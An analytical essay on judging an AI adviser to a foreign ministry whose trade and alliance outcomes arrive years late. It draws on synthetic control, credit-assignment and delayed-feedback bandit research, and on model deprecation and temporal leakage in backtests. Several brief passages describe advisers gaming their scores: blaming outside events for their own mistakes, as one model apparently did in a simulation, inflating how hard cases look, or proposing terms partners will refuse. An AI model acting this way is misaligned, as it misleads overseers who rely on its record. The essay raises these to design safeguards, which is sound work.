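Hannan (2017), in *The Impact of Trade Agreements in Latin America*, applied the method to 61 cases from agreements that took effect between 1989 and 1996. Each case was one country's exports to another, matched on past exports and on characteristics such as distance, income and population. She hoped matching would reduce the bias that arises because countries tend to sign agreements with partners they would have traded more with anyway.

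Average exports grew by 76.4 percentage points more over ten years than those of the artificial pairs. The largest traders dominate that average, but only 31 of the 61 pairs gained, and the median gain was 9.9 points. Estimates ranged from a loss of 968 points, for Bolivia's exports to Ecuador, to a gain of 4,756 for Costa Rica's exports to Mexico. Without the gains above 1,000 points, the mean across pairs drops from 132.6 to −2.7. The method may be good enough to judge trade agreements in general, but a ministry that scored its adviser on the estimate for each agreement would train the adviser largely on outliers.

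According to Hannan, an estimate is accurate only if the artificial case closely matches the real one before signing, nothing else happens to the treated country alone, and the agreement doesn't affect the comparison countries. Because ordinary significance tests don't apply, researchers run placebo tests, which use the same method on cases that had no agreement. If those show "effects" just as large, the real estimate is weak evidence that the agreement had an effect.

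Most of these conditions are hard to meet in the British case. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimated that leaving the EU had reduced GDP by 6% to 8% by 2025. Its synthetic Britain was 61.4% United States, 10.9% Estonia and 9.5% Greece, and five other countries made up the rest. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, objects that another 8% of growth would have put Britain far ahead of its European peers and behind only the United States in the G7, which he considers unlikely.

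Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can be sensitive to assumptions, so they averaged the results of five ways of weighting up to 33 countries. Britain did worse than the comparison under all five. They also acknowledge that comparing countries can't fully separate the effects of Brexit from those of the pandemic, and that Brexit probably harmed other European economies too, which would make its effect on Britain look smaller.

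A second method, which gave better protection against events in the interval, compared British firms that had depended heavily on the EU before the Brexit vote with firms that hadn't. All of these firms went through the pandemic, so much of its effect cancels out, as a recession's does when two advisers from the same year are compared. This method typically gave smaller estimates than the first, probably in part because the vote also hurt less exposed firms through their customers and suppliers. A ministry could make a similar comparison between the industries that an agreement covers and those it leaves out.

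A comparison with countries that signed nothing measures the value of having an agreement. To score an adviser, the ministry needs to know whether this adviser's terms were better than the ones its diplomats would have chosen, which requires comparable agreements negotiated without the adviser. A new alliance is even harder to evaluate because it has no earlier record to match.

### Correcting the forecast for outside events

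The ministry can also adjust its expectations without reference to other countries. After a recession, the usual baseline of 0.6 is too high, so the ministry can replace it with the success rate it would have forecast at signing had it known a recession was coming.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a football match. Alice plays badly among strangers, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. An ordinary algorithm would reinforce everything Alice did. Since Alice's play didn't cause Megan's skill, their algorithm can include that skill in the baseline afterwards. The expected result is then close to a win, so Alice learns almost nothing from winning. Mesnard and colleagues proved that this correction keeps the training signal right on average and doesn't increase the baseline's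 errors, as long as the added information is independent of the action, given what was known when the action was taken.

Allowing for events helps more when they explain more of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a quarter of agreements meet a recession and succeed 30% of the time, while the rest succeed 70% of the time. Using 0.3 and 0.7 as baselines instead of the overall average of 0.6 reduces the variance of the training signal from 0.24 to 0.21. Even with a recession severe enough to cut the chance of success by 40 points, allowing for it reduces the number of agreements the ministry needs by only about an eighth.

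Learning about outside events separately may help more. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proved that a system can learn with much less experience if it knows which parts of its environment its actions don't affect. A ministry has decades of data on oil prices and world trade, so it needn't use its ten scores a year to learn how they behave.

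### Correcting for too much

The danger is correcting for an event that the advice helped to cause. In this example, Terms A require the partner to cut farm subsidies quickly, which makes its government more likely to fall, while Terms B allow a slower cut.

| | Terms A | Terms B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the partner's government falls | 40% | 10% |
| Success if the government survives | 85% | 80% |
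| Success if the government falls | 25% | 20% |
| Success overall | 61% | 74% |

Terms B are better than terms A by 13 points overall. But a ministry that treats the fall of a government as bad luck will compare them separately for governments that survived and governments that fell, and terms A will look five points better in both groups. This correction leaves out the main harm of terms A, which is that they make governments more likely to fall, so training on the corrected results would make the adviser favour terms A.

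Advice on alliances can bring about the shifts in power and changes of regime that Leeds found to predict broken promises. An arms sale shifts power, and aid can keep a regime in office or help to discredit it. An evaluator could easily make this mistake by correcting for these events because they predict broken promises.

Mesnard and colleagues give a formula that allows for events the action influenced, but it requires knowing how much more likely each action was given the event. To use it, the ministry would have to know how strongly each set of terms affects the partner's government, which is a large part of what it is trying to find out.

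Other methods for separating skill from luck can fail even on tiny problems. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a problem in which the first choice leads down one of two paths. On one path the last choice decides whether the system is rewarded, and on the other a coin toss does. None of the prominent existing methods they examined divided the credit correctly. Their own method did, by working out how the result would have changed if some actions had been different and everything unaffected by them had stayed the same. They tested it on three small problems in which a computer could generate the alternatives, which nobody can do for a treaty.

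At signing, the ministry could list the events it will correct for, including only those that the advice could hardly influence. The world oil price would usually qualify, and so would an earthquake. The partner's growth rate would not, because the agreement is supposed to affect it. Even the oil price is doubtful if the adviser works for the government of the United States or China. The adviser should not help draw up the list, since it may blame outside events for its own mistakes, as one model did in the vegetable-buying simulation.

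If the terms were decided by lot, the ministry should not correct for doubtful events. The uncorrected comparison is already right on average, so a correction can at best reduce noise, and a mistaken one adds a bias that more data won't remove. If the terms were not decided by lot, leaving an event out is also risky, because it may be a confounder. The ministry could then calculate the score with and without the correction, and give it less weight if the results differ widely.

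### Hard cases and safe partners

Governments don't consult advisers on a random selection of problems. If diplomats handle routine agreements themselves and refer the difficult ones to the AI adviser, the adviser's record will look poor even if its advice is good. Suppose the diplomats succeed in 80% of the easy cases they keep, and the adviser succeeds in 50% of the hard ones, where the diplomats would have managed 40%. The adviser appears 30 points worse than the diplomats, although it is ten points better on the hard cases. Assigning cases at random would correct this, but the ministry would have to accept losing some agreements that the adviser might have saved.

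The opposite problem arises when the adviser helps choose the ministry's partners. Suppose a safe partner would keep an agreement 95% of the time under any terms, while a risky one would keep it 10% of the time under ordinary terms and 40% under the adviser's. With a baseline of 0.6, training pushes the adviser towards the safe partner with an average strength of 0.35 and away from the risky one with an average strength of 0.2, even though its advice quadruples the chance of success with the risky partner and makes no difference with the safe one.

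An adviser trained this way might learn to steer the ministry away from major powers and non-democracies, which Leeds found more likely to break their promises. Most governments can't avoid dealing with such states. Where the ministry chooses the partner, the adviser can still improve its record by proposing terms so strict that doubtful partners refuse to sign, because an unsigned agreement can't score 0. To prevent this, the ministry can score every case it refers to the adviser, including those that end without an agreement, since trade after eight years can be measured in both cases.

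The baseline should also reflect how hard each case is. If it equals the chance of success under the terms the diplomats would have used, the adviser earns an average of zero with the safe partner and 0.30 with the risky one. Someone other than the adviser should estimate that chance before the advice is given, because the adviser would gain by making every case sound difficult.

Even an honest estimator would have only thin and conflicting evidence. Long describes one study that found alliances between democracies last substantially longer than others, and another that found democracies are less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid. A democratic partner could therefore be an easy case if the ministry scores how long the alliance lasts, but a hard one if it scores whether the ally fights.

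## What a bad policy costs before it is corrected

In the example of ten agreements a year, the ministry signs 80 agreements before it sees a score. If the adviser's policy succeeds 40% of the time and the best alternative would succeed 60% of the time, the expected loss is

80 × 0.2 = 16 extra failures

Many of those 16 agreements will not have failed yet at the end of the eighth year. The ministry might still rescue some by renegotiating, but it has no scores to show that it should try.

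The first scores leave a lot of doubt about whether a policy is bad. If the ministry drops any policy that has four or fewer successes in its first ten scores, it will drop this bad policy 63% of the time and an equally new policy with a 60% success rate 17% of the time. At the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing a 40% success rate from a known rate of 60% takes about 47 scores, which the ministry won't have until the 13th year. By then it will have signed 130 agreements, with 26 extra failures.

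A four-year lag would halve the initial loss to eight, but a patient partner would gain from pretending for four years.

### Why delay can add to the loss or multiply it

Theorists study this problem using a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay raises regret, or loss relative to the best choices. The increase depends on G, the largest number of results outstanding at any time, which is about 80 for the ministry.

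Suppose first that the environment is random, so each policy has a fixed chance of success. With one good policy and one worse one, the bound is

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + gap between the policies × G

The added term is 0.2 × 80 = 16, the same as in the direct count. It stays at 16 however many decades the ministry continues, because an eight-year-old result is as informative as a new one when the odds haven't changed. The algorithm stores results in a queue for each option and feeds them to an ordinary learning algorithm as if they had just occurred, so delay harms only the choices it made while results were outstanding.

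In an adversarial environment, an opponent can arrange the results in whatever pattern is worst for the learner, and an old result may reveal little about the next one. The bound becomes

regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(n ÷ (G + 1))

where f(n) is the bound without delay after n decisions. Here the algorithm runs G + 1 separate copies of a learner, and each copy waits for its last result before choosing again. The ministry would need 81 copies, each learning from one agreement in 81. Because f usually grows with the square root of n, the bound ends up √81, or nine, times as high as it would be without delay.

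Joulani and colleagues had no proof that these bounds were the best possible when the learner sees only the result of its own choice. Later work has largely settled this. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, gave one algorithm that nearly matches the known lower limits in both environments without being told which it is in. For an adversarial environment, its regret is at most of the order of

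√(K × T) + √D

for K options, T decisions and a total delay of D. With two policies and 400 agreements, which would take the ministry 40 years, the terms are about 28 and 179, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With a fixed lag, both terms grow with the square root of T, so the delay still acts as a multiplier.

For a random environment, Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm cuts the ministry's fixed loss from 16 to about eight. It divides its choices equally between the two policies before any results arrive, so only 40 of the first 80 agreements use the worse one. A ministry that picked one policy by tossing a coin would also lose eight on average, but it would risk losing 16 and would have no results from the other policy for comparison.

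Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, found that delay also adds a term of order √D for some choices on a continuous scale, possibly including the size of a concession.

Another way to reduce the number of outstanding results is to stop waiting at a cut-off date. Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, studied this for websites that never learn for certain that a customer won't buy. In their model, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is proportional to 1 ÷ √share, where the share is the fraction of results that arrive before the cut-off. If 70% of failed agreements failed within four years, as with the bad decisions at British banks, a four-year cut-off would raise that regret by about 20% and leave 40 agreements outstanding instead of 80.

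### Which environment an adapting counterparty resembles

A partner that doesn't know how the ministry scores its adviser, and reacts only to its own circumstances, is fairly close to the random case. Once partners learn the rule and change their behaviour, old results no longer reflect how they act, and the adversarial bound is the safer guide. The algorithm from Schlisselberg and colleagues never abandons an option completely, because an opponent could make it the best option as soon as the learner stopped trying it. For the same reason, a ministry would occasionally have to offer terms it had discarded after they failed.

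Even the adversarial bound can understate the loss. Ordinary regret measures how much better another policy would have done against the partner's actual behaviour, but that policy might have changed the behaviour. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret, which accounts for the partner's reactions. Suppose strict terms in the first agreement offend a partner so much that it lets every later agreement fail. Ordinary regret is zero because no later choice would have helped, but a ministry that had opened with lenient terms would have lost nothing.

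Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee its average policy regret will shrink over time if the opponent's memory is unlimited. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of past decisions, a learner can succeed by keeping each policy for a batch of decisions longer than that memory and judging the batch as a whole. A ministry that did this would learn even more slowly than it already does.

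A real partner, though, wants better terms for itself and doesn't usually care whether the ministry's adviser fails. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, modelled a far-sighted agent that may accept a loss now to mislead a learner. If the learner sees each of the agent's actions only after D rounds, the most the agent would sacrifice in one round is

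δ^D ÷ (1 − δ)

where δ is the agent's discount factor and its payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1. Taking a round as a year, an eight-year delay limits the sacrifice to 0.19 for the impatient partner described earlier (δ = 0.7). For the patient partner (δ = 0.9) the limit is 4.3, which is more than it could lose in a year and so rules nothing out. The delay would have to reach 22 years before the limit fell below 1.

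Delay has a benefit that the other bounds leave out, because a self-interested agent gains less by misleading a learner that reacts slowly. In several of the settings that Haghtalab and colleagues studied, dealing with such agents adds to regret without multiplying it. A self-interested agent is therefore probably easier to learn about than an adversary, but harder than a random environment.

*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent result, covers another intermediate case, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Its algorithm's regret is of order √(T + D) against an arbitrary opponent, but falls to a fixed amount proportional to G + 1 if the opponent uses the same algorithm. A ministry can't count on this smaller regret because its partners are unlikely to use its learning method, most agreements are meant to benefit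 both sides, and the players in the model learn how small changes to their choices would have affected the result, which is much more information than a score of 1 or 0.

### Models that retire before their scores arrive

All of these bounds assume that the learner is still in use when the result arrives. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, 12 months after the date in the model's name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026, after 14 months. It promises customers at least 60 days' notice. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. A ministry that changed models every year would be using its ninth model when the first one's scores arrived.

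The ministry can still test a new model on an old case by giving it the files, asking what it would have recommended, and checking whether it avoids the terms that failed. The files must contain only what was known on the day of the advice, which is hard to ensure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example of a date-restricted search that returned an article about how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant only because of events on 6 January 2021, so its presence hinted at what had happened. A ministry should therefore freeze each file when it receives the advice, instead of reconstructing it eight years later.

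The outcomes of old cases may also have leaked into the new model's training data. A common check is whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came after the models' training data ended. The check still made four of the five appear to have memorised answers, because models know more about the period just before their training data ended and so do better on questions close to that date, even without having seen the answers.

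Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone cannot distinguish memory from skill, however many questions a tester uses. A model that moves its forecast only halfway towards a remembered result still gets 75% of the improvement in its Brier score that perfect recall would bring.

One remedy they suggest is to compare the new model with an older one that cannot have been trained on the results. A retired model could serve this purpose. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Anthropic's commitment to preserve models' weights, or parameters. If the ministry could get access to a 2026 model in 2034, that model would contain no information about how the agreements of 2026 turned out. But the comparison works only if, leakage aside, the timing of questions affects both models' performance in the same way. Zhang and Stadie also warn that a control model that is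 too weak, as an eight-year-old model might well be, makes leakage look larger than it is.

The ministry could also carry over a reward model, which is trained to predict the score a piece of advice would earn. *RewardBench 2* (2025) suggests that this works better for choosing between answers than for training. Across 113 reward models, those with higher benchmark scores were generally better at picking the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87. In training experiments with 17 reward models, even top scorers often failed to improve the model being trained if it had a different base model from theirs. The researchers recommend reusing the recipe for a good reward model instead of the model itself. The ministry could therefore keep its scored recommendations, retrain the reward model for each new adviser, and use the old one in the meantime to choose among drafts.

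Rules for using advisers are probably the easiest thing to carry over from one model to the next. If agreements with large concessions at signing fail more often whichever model recommended them, the ministry can require every later model to recommend concessions in instalments. To find such patterns, the ministry has to record which model gave the advice, what terms it recommended and what terms ministers adopted.

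### How central banks act before the results are in

Central banks have faced long lags for decades. In 1959 the economist Milton Friedman told the US Congress that monetary policy operates "with a long lag and with a lag that varies widely", as Marketplace (2023) recounts. At the time, the Federal Reserve tried to raise interest rates when the economy was growing too fast, and Friedman doubted that this worked. Cagan and Schwartz wrote that, given how limited forecasts were, a longer lag makes it less practical to steer the economy over short periods.

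Havranek and Rusnak (2013), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, collected 67 studies of how long prices take to reach their lowest point after a rise in interest rates. The average was 29 months, with a range of 25 to 50 months in developed economies. A committee that sets rates eight times a year would make about 19 decisions in that time, so it too makes many decisions before it sees the full effect of the first.

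Central banks deal with this by acting on forecasts. Anna Breman, the governor of New Zealand's central bank, said that it bases decisions on where it expects inflation to go, not on where inflation is today, and adjusts its plans as new information arrives (Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *RBNZ Governor Anna Breman* (2026)). Suppose a bank forecasts that prices will be 0.9% too high in two and a half years. In the studies that Havranek and Rusnak collected, raising the interest rate by one percentage point lowered prices by up to 0.9% on average, so the bank might raise its rate by one point now. Output responds first, and prices follow only after about one and a half to two years, according to the Atlanta Fed (2022). If output falls faster than expected, the bank can reverse part of the rise before prices have responded much.

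A central bank can check its forecasts later. Alan Taylor, who helps set interest rates at the Bank of England, describes the Bank's first such evaluation in *Central reservations* (2026). The Bank's forecast errors after the Covid pandemic were historically large. To find out why, staff put the energy prices and other conditions that actually followed into the models behind the August 2021 forecast. Much of the peak error came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and from other global factors. A ministry could rerun its own forecasts in this way, adding only events that its advice could not have influenced.

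Taylor also describes a less excusable error. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank's inflation forecasts were persistently too high. He blames this partly on a market measure of future interest rates used in the forecasts. Staff built each forecast on the one before, so distortions could accumulate. A ministry that acts on forecasts could likewise repeat one mistaken assumption in many agreements.

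Waiting would probably be worse. In another speech, Taylor recalls that governments in the 1970s let an inflationary shock spread for years, and that regaining control then took much more drastic and painful action. But a central bank can change its rate again within weeks, whereas a ministry can seldom undo a treaty. Central banks also have long runs of frequent data. They benefit when markets anticipate their decisions, because financial conditions then adjust sooner, but a partner government that anticipates a ministry's next move may use that knowledge against it.

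### Alarms that can stop a policy

The nearest equivalent for a ministry is an alarm, an early indicator that can stop a policy but never earns the adviser a reward. If advisers were rewarded when the alarm didn't go off, training would favour terms with easy early deadlines, and the alarm would soon stop giving useful warnings. An alarm still selects among advisers, but only when something looks badly wrong.

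Suppose the ministry checks each agreement three years after signing. As in the earlier example, 10% of agreements that will succeed and 50% of those that will fail have missed a scheduled tariff cut by then. The ministry suspends the policy if at least nine of its first 20 agreements have missed a cut.

| Policy's true success rate | Average number of missed cuts in 20 | Chance that the alarm stops it |
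|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.2 | 5% |
| 40% | 6.8 | 21% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 62% |

This alarm is fairly good at detecting a disastrous policy, but it would usually miss one that is merely worse than the alternative, such as the policy that causes 16 extra failures. For the policy with a 10% success rate, it would go off at the end of the fifth year, after 50 agreements and 25 extra failures. Waiting for the first late scores would mean 90 agreements and 45 extra failures.

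The ministry should keep scoring agreements made under a suspended policy, because their late results show whether the alarm was correct. Renegotiating the agreements may save some of them, but their scores will then no longer measure the original advice.

A counterparty can keep an alarm from going off by making the third-year tariff cut on time, then break the agreement later. The fact that an alarm has not gone off is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good.

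A partner can also trigger the alarm on purpose to end a policy that serves the ministry well but gives the partner strict terms. Suppose a partner loses 2 by missing a tariff cut, and would gain 1 a year for eight years from softer terms in its next agreement, worth about 5.1 today with δ = 0.9. If five of the 20 partners deliberately miss a cut, the chance of stopping a policy with a 60% success rate rises from 5% to 57%. Each of the five loses 2 for an expected gain of about 2.7. If a single missed cut could stop the policy, one partner could do this alone and gain more.

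The best protection is to ensure that stopping a policy doesn't lead to softer terms. If the ministry responds by offering smaller concessions to everyone, a partner gains nothing by triggering the alarm. The ministry can also review alarms in batches and check whether the missed cuts come mainly from partners that would benefit from a change. Reviewing in batches follows the advice of Haghtalab and colleagues to react slowly to a strategic agent, but the delay makes the alarms less useful.

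### Smaller, shorter and fewer commitments

The ministry can also limit how much is at stake while it waits. If it starts with agreements a quarter of the usual size, the expected 16 extra failures do as much damage as four full-sized ones. The number of scores stays the same, since a small agreement is scored 1 or 0, just like a large one. But small agreements are better at limiting losses than at showing which partners can be trusted with larger ones, because they may be easier to keep, and a partner that wants a large concession later has good reason to behave well until it gets one.

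Expiry clauses limit how long a mistake lasts. If every agreement lapses after four years unless both sides renew it, the ministry can end a bad policy within four years of discovering it, without breaking any promises. But renewal dates give a partner another deadline to behave for and a chance to demand better terms. Businesses may also invest less under a trade agreement that could soon end. An enemy can use an alliance's published expiry date to decide when to attack. The scoring rule must also stop counting a planned expiry as a failure.

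A cap limits how many agreements can use one untested policy. The table shows the cap's effect when the new policy succeeds 40% of the time and the ministry uses terms with a known 60% success rate for the other agreements.

| New-policy agreements a year | Extra failures before any score | Year in which 47 scores are in | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 13th | 26 |
| 5 | 8 | 18th | 18 |
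| 2 | 3.2 | 32nd | 12.8 |

The strictest cap causes the least damage but takes 32 years to produce firm evidence. If the new policy were better, succeeding 80% of the time, a cap of two a year would also mean 12.8 fewer successes before the first score, because 64 of the first 80 agreements would use the older terms. A cap of about half seems a reasonable starting point when the ministry has little idea which policy is better.

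Caps also have to allow for models being replaced. If the ministry replaces its model each year and treats every new model as a new policy, no policy will receive more than ten scores. It would do better to define a policy by its terms, such as concessions in yearly instalments, and keep counting results when the model changes.
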